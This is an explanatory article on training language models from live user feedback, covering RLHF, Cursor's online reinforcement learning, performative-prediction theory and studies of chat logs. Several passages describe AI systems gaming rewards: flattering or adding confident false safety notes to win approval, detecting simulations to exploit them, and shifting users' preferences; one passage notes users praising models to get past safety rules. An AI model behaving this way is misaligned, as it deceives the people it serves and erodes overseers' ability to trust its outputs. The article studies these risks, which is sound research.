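# Training AI models on product feedback: how it changes the training signal, and the risks

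## How user behaviour becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. A training signal is any information engineers use to make those adjustments, such as a label, a rating or a reward. Chatbot makers first took these signals from text collected in advance and from people paid to write or rate answers. Increasingly, they also take them from people using the product. Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately judge an answer, for example with a thumbs-up, and implicit feedback when the company infers a judgement from their behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit or sending an annoyed follow-up.

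People using a product are trying to get something done rather than judge answers, and the model being trained helped produce what they react to. Some researchers therefore conclude that signals from user behaviour are less trustworthy than they look. Others reply that real users run into mistakes that paid raters and simulations miss.

### From a prompt to a changed weight

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model practises predicting the next word across a vast body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, and they improve as training adjusts its weights over millions of sentences. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be useful. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it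 further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often answers written by annotators (people paid to write or rate answers under written guidelines).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. For example, a coding assistant might be asked to stop a function from crashing when it receives an empty list. The model produces two edits, A and B. An annotator reads both, consults the guidelines and marks A as better. Many thousands of such choices, each with a small influence, train a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. In the standard version, the reward model gives each edit a score $r$, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators'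 choices. The main model then writes new edits, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the main model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring edits for all users.

In *Learning on the job*, a talk to software engineers, Feng (2026) divides the training cycle into four steps: send the model a prompt, grade its answer, compute a weight update, and copy the new weights to the machines that run the model. In the conventional process, all four happen inside the laboratory. Research, training, testing and release follow in order, and the weights then stay fixed until the next version.

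In a live training loop, a company deploys a model, collects data on its customers' behaviour, retrains the model on that data and deploys it again. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, works this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) as often as every five hours. Most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a named model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

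### Four things a company can do with a kept edit

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix how her code handles an empty list, and she keeps the edit. The product may store a note about how she likes errors handled and insert it into later prompts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this kind of memory as a separate database that the model can consult while its weights stay frozen. Deleting the note removes the effect. OpenAI accordingly gives ChatGPT users separate settings for memory and training. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that stored errors can still spread across sessions and change a model's behaviour after it has passed its safety evaluation, even though its weights haven't changed. The paper recommends that developers keep versions of memories and of checkpoints, and be able to undo either separately.

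The company may instead use the conversation as training text. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. In the simplest form, the model learns to predict the transcript as it would any other document. This doesn't require anyone to approve of the model's responses, so rejected edits can enter the data as easily as kept ones unless someone filters them out.

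A third possibility is to turn the programmer's action into a label, "kept" or "not kept", and train a reward model on many such labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with heart reactions to a chatbot's messages, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Such a model can score responses that no user has seen, and it also reproduces users' habits, good or bad.

Finally, the company can use the action itself as the reward. Cursor's autocomplete system, Tab, shows how little machinery this takes. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

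$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training favours showing a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The weights then move along the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion, $R$ the reward it earned, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes that suggestion. The update makes each suggestion more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative. The average runs over suggestions from the current model, so the method needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the same version that is being trained. Each update makes the old data stale, which is why Cursor releases new checkpoints to users quickly.

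Someone still has to decide which behaviour counts as approval. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with an open-source coding tool, in which the software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. Training then treats a programmer who looked away to answer the phone as having disliked the suggestion.

### How a user's action differs from an annotator's rating

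The annotator compared edits A and B in order to judge them, whereas the programmer was trying to finish her work. She may have kept the edit because it was right, because it looked right, or because she planned to fix it later and forgot. A thumbs-up is closer to a judgement, though each user applies their own standard. The design of the button also affects how informative the vote is. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to examine feedback forms in 32 AI products. They point out that a yes-or-no vote doesn't show which aspect of a response prompted it, a weakness that ordinary RLHF shares.

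The annotator has only a prompt and two edits, while the programmer has the rest of the code, knows what it is for, and can run it. This is the strongest point in favour of the programmer's signal, but people often ask for help with things they cannot check. Someone who could not have written a fix may not notice the security hole in it.

Product use also gives the model more information about the person judging its output. An annotation task usually reveals little about the rater, and all the raters follow the same guidelines. In a product, the prompt may contain the programmer's files, her earlier messages and stored notes about her, so training could in principle teach the model to treat careful and careless users differently. There is some evidence that models pick up related cues. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's Federico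 Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulation to raise its reward. Telling one user from another would be a further step.

Annotation and product feedback both leave people out. Annotators are a small hired group. Explicit feedback comes only from users who choose to give it, and at Meta only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Implicit feedback covers far more users, but it misses those who gave up on the product and everyone who is affected by the programmer's code but never used the assistant. If her edit loses a customer's order six months later, the model will already have been trained on the reward for that edit.

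Annotators' labels are easier to check than users' reactions. A second annotator can rate the same two edits under the same guidelines, and the rate of disagreement measures how noisy the labels are. A user's reaction, however, happens only once. As Feng says of customer-support conversations, a recording cannot show how the same customer would have responded to a different reply. An engineer could inspect the programmer's edit later and find out whether it was correct, but that would not reveal why she kept it.

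### The argument that live training is risky

These differences feed an argument with four premises:

1. Training makes more likely whatever raises the training signal, whether or not the developers wanted it.
2. In a live training loop, the signal comes from people who act for their own purposes and see only part of what makes a response good.
3. The model's responses influence how those people act, and therefore influence the signal.
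4. The weights keep changing after release, whereas safety tests examine one version at a time.

User behaviour can produce poor training data. If programmers often keep faulty edits, a coding assistant trained on their choices learns to write edits that people keep, including faulty ones. Some users may also give dishonest or strategic feedback to change what a model learns, which is called feedback poisoning.

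Adding premise 3 leads to manipulation. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Feedback gaming is reward hacking that wins people's approval through flattery, deception or manipulation. If programmers keep more edits when they read a confident note saying the function is now safe, our coding assistant could raise its score by attaching one. It needs no plan to deceive, because it will learn to add the note through trial and error if the note works. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI named a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one cause of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Social media is an older comparison. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who fears the consequences of a fast, personalised feedback loop that a company owns.

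The third alleged consequence is weaker oversight, which has two causes. One is that test results go out of date. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment. Similarly, Chan writes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that does not change.

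The other cause is the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a cycle in which people who supervise AI agents get tired and approve work without examining it. If the company counts those approvals as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, and scrutiny falls further. The paper stresses that this can happen without developers intending it, whenever approval doesn't reliably mean that the work was well checked.

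Some of these premises are more secure than others. The first is close to a description of what reinforcement learning does. The second is true of some signals more than others, and only data on actual users can show how much. The third applies to paid raters as well as users, since a confident note can sway either. But live training also involves repeated contact with the same people and information about them, and no guideline tells the programmer to ignore the note and read the code. The fourth concerns frequent updates, but developers can test frequently too. Cursor runs every Composer checkpoint through a set of evaluations and deploys it only if it finds no significant regression. Still, fifty consecutive checkpoints can each pass a comparison with the previous one even if the fiftieth behaves quite differently from the first.

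### The case for learning from use

User feedback comes from the people a product serves, whose preferences may differ from those of annotators. Han and colleagues argue that RLHF optimises for preferences defined by researchers and assumes that annotators share users' preferences. They argue that this assumption fails once a model serves a huge and varied public. For example, an annotator may prefer a long, well-explained fix when working programmers want two lines. User feedback also costs little and arrives continuously. Frik and colleagues note that audits and formal risk assessments cost too much to run all the time, so a company can learn of problems sooner from its users.

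Developers of coding models build simulated environments where a model can attempt a task thousands of times. Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well for Composer, but that users are much harder to simulate than computers, and that a model trained to imitate users introduces its own errors. They add that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, where real users with work to do will object, than in a simulation, where it just produces a higher score. This holds only where users can notice the cheating.

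The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, extends the point about simulation well beyond coding. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or a court case a thousand times to find out which move worked. Developers also need deployment to learn what people use a model for and which mistakes it makes in those uses. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that real use brings a stream of tasks that no training set can anticipate. Patel concedes that the amount of data weight updates need is a serious limit. Cursor's Tab uses over 400 million requests a day to learn one objective, which edits users accept. So far, live training captures what users have in common and loses most of what is specific to one programmer's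 workplace.

The best-known general statement of the favourable view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They call an expert's rating "prejudgement" because the expert rates an action without waiting for its consequences. A model trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from what happens afterwards, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a fitness assistant. A user's report can be grounded too, since someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than an expert who has only read it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed went further, arguing that a model has to keep updating because the world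 is far more complex than any simulator.

This argument supports some kinds of product feedback much better than others. If an edit is still in the codebase a week later, after the tests have run, that is evidence about its consequences. A heart that a user taps right after reading a message provides very little such evidence, because the user may have read a recipe, for example, but hasn't cooked it. Like the annotator, the user is judging the response before seeing its results, but with less training.

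Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that such systems may be harder to interpret. They also see a safety benefit in their proposed reward function, which combines grounded signals and adjusts the combination over time according to users' satisfaction. This would let people correct a model step by step when they see it pursuing the wrong goal, though Silver and Sutton do not promise perfect alignment. The proposal depends on users' satisfaction continuing to reflect how things are going, but under premise 3 the model can influence that satisfaction.

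## Theory: what happens when a model influences the feedback it learns from

The case against live training relies on the premise that a model's responses affect the feedback that trains its successor. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that systems which keep updating often influence their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. These feedback loops are hardest to notice when they are slow. In a direct loop, a model affects the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, and a change to either alters what people click on in both.

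### Where repeated retraining leads

The mathematical theory of such loops is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, a model learns from a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from using a model with weights $\theta$. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

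$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $Z$ is one example from the data and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits that example. Each turn of the live training loop thus finds the weights with the lowest average loss on data from people using the current model. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

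Here is an invented example. Suppose we can measure a chatbot's agreeableness with one number, $m$, and that users' taste for agreement is $1 + 0.5m$. They want some agreement anyway, and they get used to what the chatbot gives them. Each retraining sets the model's agreeableness to match users' current taste:

$$m_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,m_t.$$

A model that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, with the remaining distance halving each time. A survey before deployment would have measured users' taste as 1, so the model approaches twice what users originally wanted, even though each retraining exactly matched what they wanted at the time. If we replace 0.5 with 1.2, the sequence runs 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit.

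Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for settling down. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by one unit. $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large $\gamma$ means that the data determine the best model more precisely. $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the chatbot example with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition for convergence is $\varepsilon < 1$, which 0.5 satisfies and 1.2 does not. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in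 which retraining fails to converge when any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples without a stable point, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, and the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues define the optimal point as the model with the lowest loss on the data that it itself produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

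Unlike in retraining, $\theta$ now appears twice, so the search accounts for how each candidate would change the data. The paper illustrates this with a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. The coin has a natural tilt $\mu$, to which the forecast adds $\varepsilon$ times the model's parameter. The stable parameter is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.2, the stable model forecasts heads with 75% probability when heads is favoured, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is overconfident, its squared error is slightly lower because its forecasts make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

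In the chatbot example the two points coincide at 2, where the model matches taste perfectly. But "optimal" means only that the loss is as low as possible, and the loss doesn't measure whether a taste of 2 is better for users than a taste of 1. Product feedback wouldn't reveal a problem either, because users of the chatbot at 2 would report that its agreeableness was exactly right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that the data a stable model induces cannot refute its optimality.

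### When changing users becomes profitable

In the chatbot example, each retraining treats users' current tastes as given, so no step of training rewards changing them, but they drift anyway. Training for the optimal point can reward such changes, because a model can lower its loss by making people easier to predict or satisfy. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, recommend optimising for that point directly because stable models can perform far worse. This makes sense for a bank that wants a good forecast, but training a chatbot this way would reward it for changing its users.

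*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such an incentive can appear by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. An incentive to cause this shift is present if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method gives the algorithm no way to learn this, and revealed if the algorithm can learn to exploit it. Such shifts can be good. For example, a collision warning changes traffic data by preventing collisions.

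One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent that behaved as intended would defect every time, and ordinary agents did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents side by side, repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and varies their settings. Many agents then cooperated, sacrificing immediate reward for a better next round. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. It also sometimes emerged without an outer loop. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of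 five runs. Their current and previous moves were usually the same, so cooperation coincided with the high reward that earlier cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in the topics they were shown, and those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users drifted faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with the outer loop caused more drift only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit their influence on users. The simulation guaranteed some drift by design, so the informative result is the difference the outer loop made.

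A company that tries several checkpoints on users for a few weeks and keeps the one with the best retention is also running an outer loop, even if it trained each checkpoint only on immediate reactions. Selection among a handful of candidates would be much weaker than in these experiments. Still, whether a system has an incentive to change its users depends on how the company chooses between models as well as on the training objective.

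### Which version of the user should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a more general form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state $c$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change $c$. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the AI's action, the total reward over $H$ steps could be

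$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{c_t}(s_t,a_t),$$

in which the person judges each step as they are at that moment. Replacing $c_t$ with $c_0$ gives all the judging to the person as they were at the start, and $c_H$ gives it to the person they become.

For example, Bob might not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him one, it loses 100 points of reward, but Bob becomes a believer and gives it 100 points each time it shows him another. An AI that maximises the total reward over three steps, as Bob gives it at the time, does better by converting him. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would never want to see such material, and the converted Bob, who would always want to. We can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right, since the same payoffs could describe a pupil who hates music lessons at first and later loves them.

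*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and other co-authors, shows how large the disagreement can be in simulation. A recommender trained without a penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 by users' final preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. Someone who looked only at the scores based on final preferences would have chosen the recommender trained without the penalty.

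Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation an AI should maximise.

| Whose evaluation counts | Its appeal | Its problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove any reason to influence them | Can lock in early views, and can still reward influence |
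| The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves room for natural change | Gives up on helping them improve further, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural development | Rules out influence | Often leaves the AI unable to do anything |
| The person's immediate reaction only | The AI ignores later gains from influence | Quick tricks still pay, and long tasks suffer |
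| One version chosen as the right one | Gives a clear target | Someone must choose, and the AI may still change the person |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Harms no version of the person | Often only inaction qualifies |

The third answer fails in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him there while he is miserable.

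The proposals permit either too much or too little. If one version of a person has the final say, in some cases the AI will benefit that version by influencing the person in ways another version rejects. Giving every version a veto prevents this, but people change their minds about so much that the AI may not be allowed to do anything. Carroll and colleagues give counterexamples to eight proposals in very simple settings, but they don't prove that every proposal must fail, so another might do better. The lack of a perfect answer doesn't worry them much, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

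### How well the theory fits language models

When a language model is trained on feedback, the training data depend on the model, since people can only rate what it writes. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that this gives a model influence over its own training even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose a model's better answers also tend to contain a certain keyword. People's comparisons don't separate the keyword from the quality, so the reward model may learn to favour both, and reinforcement learning then amplifies both. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that the people who judge answers have often written the prompts too. Their recorded preferences therefore reflect their own purposes and whatever the model happened to produce, as well as the quality of the answer.

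Frequent retraining can help keep a reward model accurate. The reward model learns from answers by an early version of the main model, so its scores become less reliable as the main model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that periodically retraining the reward model, with more weight on old examples that resemble what the current model writes, significantly improved summarisation and chatbot performance. Fresh feedback could correct the same problem, but it would also reflect any change in users' tastes.

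The convergence proof fits less well. It requires a strongly curved loss, but a neural network's loss has many dips and flat regions when plotted against its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company deploys it. But a user who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may react differently to a new model than someone who has never used one. The invented chatbot is also trained to match a taste, while live reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a reward. If a little more agreement always wins a few more thumbs-up, training would keep pushing the model past 2.

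The mix of users changes as well. If people who dislike flattery leave, the average rating of a flattering chatbot rises without anyone changing their mind. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a company can learn about potential users from existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the paper's worst case, existing users confirm the predictions while the wider population contradicts them.

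*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to model changing tastes in generative AI. In each round, a model generates candidates, users pick the ones they like, the next model trains on those picks, and users' preferences move slightly towards what the new model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that if models train only on these picks, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. In an experiment with an image generator and ten kinds of picture, simulated users who began with the strongest possible preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplane pictures from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over when the users initially preferred them instead.

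The experiment used a formula to simulate users, whose preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. These simulated users wanted only aeroplanes from the beginning, and the settings made selection strong. The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of repeated selection than for a model's ability to change tastes. None of this work measures how strongly a real chatbot shifts what its users want, which is the number that differs between the 0.5 case and the 1.2 case.

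Training on short-term rewards weakens the incentive to change users in some cases. If a chatbot's reward depends only on the reaction to its next message, training does not reward it for influencing the user in ways that only matter ten messages later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, if an influenced person gives a higher average reward in the long run, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon (the period over which reward is counted) is long enough. But a short horizon does not remove the incentive to flatter, because flattery can win approval within a single message. A short horizon can also make matters worse by ignoring later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks but later loses readers' trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon, however, may reward encouraging addiction. The best horizon depends on whether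 the harm a company fears takes effect quickly or slowly.

### Proposed remedies

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is optimistic about strong feedback loops. Hardt assumes that people's responses have two parts, one that reflects something independent of the model, such as the quality of a video, and one that the model causes. Adding a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions turns our invented example with 1.2 into

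$$m_{t+1} = \frac{1 + 1.2\,m_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $\delta$ is greater than 0.2. A penalty of 0.5 leads to 3.33 and a penalty of 1 leads to 1.25. The penalty thus stops the runaway without recovering the original taste. What survives, as Hardt says, is the direction of the independent part, or the ranking of alternatives, and not its absolute size. That is enough for sorting videos, but it doesn't tell a developer how agreeable a chatbot should be.

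Even the ranking can change if the model influences some tastes more than others. For example, users' independent taste might be 1 for having errors corrected and 0.8 for flattery, with feedback strengths of 0.2 and 0.6. Without a penalty, retraining leads to 1.25 for corrections and 2 for flattery, which reverses the original order. A penalty of 2 restores the order, at 0.36 and 0.33, but the model then corrects and flatters much less than users wanted.

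Hardt also shows how to use three successive models to recover the part of users' taste that doesn't depend on the model. In the first version of our example, the models were at 0, 1 and 1.5. The second step was half the first, so the feedback strength must be 0.5 and the independent part must be 1, as the survey would have found. The calculation assumes that the feedback strength stays constant and that nothing besides the model changes users' taste. If users also became more agreeable for some unrelated reason, it would give the wrong answer.

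Another remedy is to keep mixing in data that the model has not influenced. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the kinds of picture stayed in nearly equal proportions when 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed set of real images and 10% came from users' picks. With the same settings, their proof would guarantee a single outcome only if users' picks made up less than one ten-billionth of the data. Since the experiment worked with a far larger share, the proof is little help in estimating how much outside data a chatbot company would need. In the invented example with 1.2, agreeableness settles at 2.5 when half the training signal comes from the original survey, and at about 1.14 when 90% does.

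The survey in this example records what users wanted before they had tried the chatbot. Giving it 90% of the weight protects them from drift but also discounts anything they have learned since, which is the lock-in problem that Carroll and colleagues identify. Like Silver and Sutton, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for using judgements that people make after acting on advice, not just during the conversation. This works well for a recipe or a bug fix, but when the advice is about politics or relationships, the chatbot may already have persuaded the person making the later judgement.

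Some remedies are meant to remove the incentive instead. Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news recommender. Sculley and colleagues had suggested adding some randomness to what a system shows, or isolating part of the data from a model's influence. A chatbot company could isolate data by leaving some randomly chosen users on an old checkpoint, then later asking both groups to rate the same answers. A difference in ratings would show that the newer model had changed people's judgements, but the company would still have to find out whether the model had taught them something or merely accustomed them to flattery.

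## Studies of conversation logs: how much user feedback says about quality

Real companies have to infer users' taste from what people type and click, whereas the invented chatbot in the last section learned from an exact measurement of it. Few people press a rating button, but many react in their next message by correcting the chatbot, rephrasing the request or occasionally thanking it. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied such messages in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and concluded that they help researchers understand users but are a noisy training signal.

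### How often people give feedback

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, so it contains more trick questions and other tests. In 109 of these conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. A polite request to label a chart's y-axis therefore counts as negative feedback.

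In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but these overstate the general rate because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which an earlier study had already found feedback. In that study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 223 LMSYS conversations and found feedback in 77. Only 9 of the 101 instances were positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% as new attempts that included feedback and 1.25% as praise.

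Complaints outnumber thanks because a complaint may get the user a better answer, while someone who gets a good answer straight away usually has no reason to write more.

Researchers need software to find the feedback in a million conversations, and it makes many mistakes. On the fully labelled conversations, Liu and colleagues' detector found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The 2024 detector found 58 of the 101 instances of feedback and raised 76 false alarms, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered many of these debatable.

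Emotional tone is another possible signal. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated 0.6% of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while a language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. The model's label matched a human reader's in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. Nam and colleagues point out that sentiment measures how the developer perceived the answer, not whether it was correct.

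### What people praise

Liu and colleagues also compared the requests that led to praise with randomly chosen requests. In both collections, the praised requests were slightly more toxic, and the examples the researchers read included users thanking models for going along with inappropriate requests. Many LMSYS users were praising a model to encourage it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, praise also tended to follow clear and demanding requests, which is more reassuring. Praise such as "great, continue" can therefore reward either good work or a safety failure, depending on the collection.

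Ratings have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to search over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's help in ways they came to regret, such as sending a message it drafted.

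This fits Silver and Sutton's argument that advice should be judged by its consequences, since the regretful users had seen the consequences and the deluded users had not recognised them. But the evidence is only correlational. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

### When training on complaints helped

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most models in the logs, write new answers to users' requests. In one condition it saw only the original request. In another it also saw the old answer and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers per condition. MT-Bench tests models on 80 short, human-written questions, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real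 users. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

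Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of any new answers on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no further training. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests was enough to produce it. Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest method, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, which lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3.

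One explanation they suggest is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows precise instructions less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. The vegan recipe is a better answer for that person, but training on it as the right answer to the original request teaches the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. In the same paper, a model used to sort real feedback classified only 48% of it as feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

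However, they mainly argue that researchers have underestimated feedback because automated judges miss the improvements. They planted errors in good answers, such as removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the errors when asked simply to improve the answer, and 96% when a simulated user explained the fix. The smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 43% and 78%. With real complaints, feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

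The researchers then asked a stronger model to judge which revision was better in the real cases where only the one that used feedback had solved the problem. The judge could declare a tie, and it chose the successful revision 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Further tests suggested that it favoured changes in style over corrections to content.

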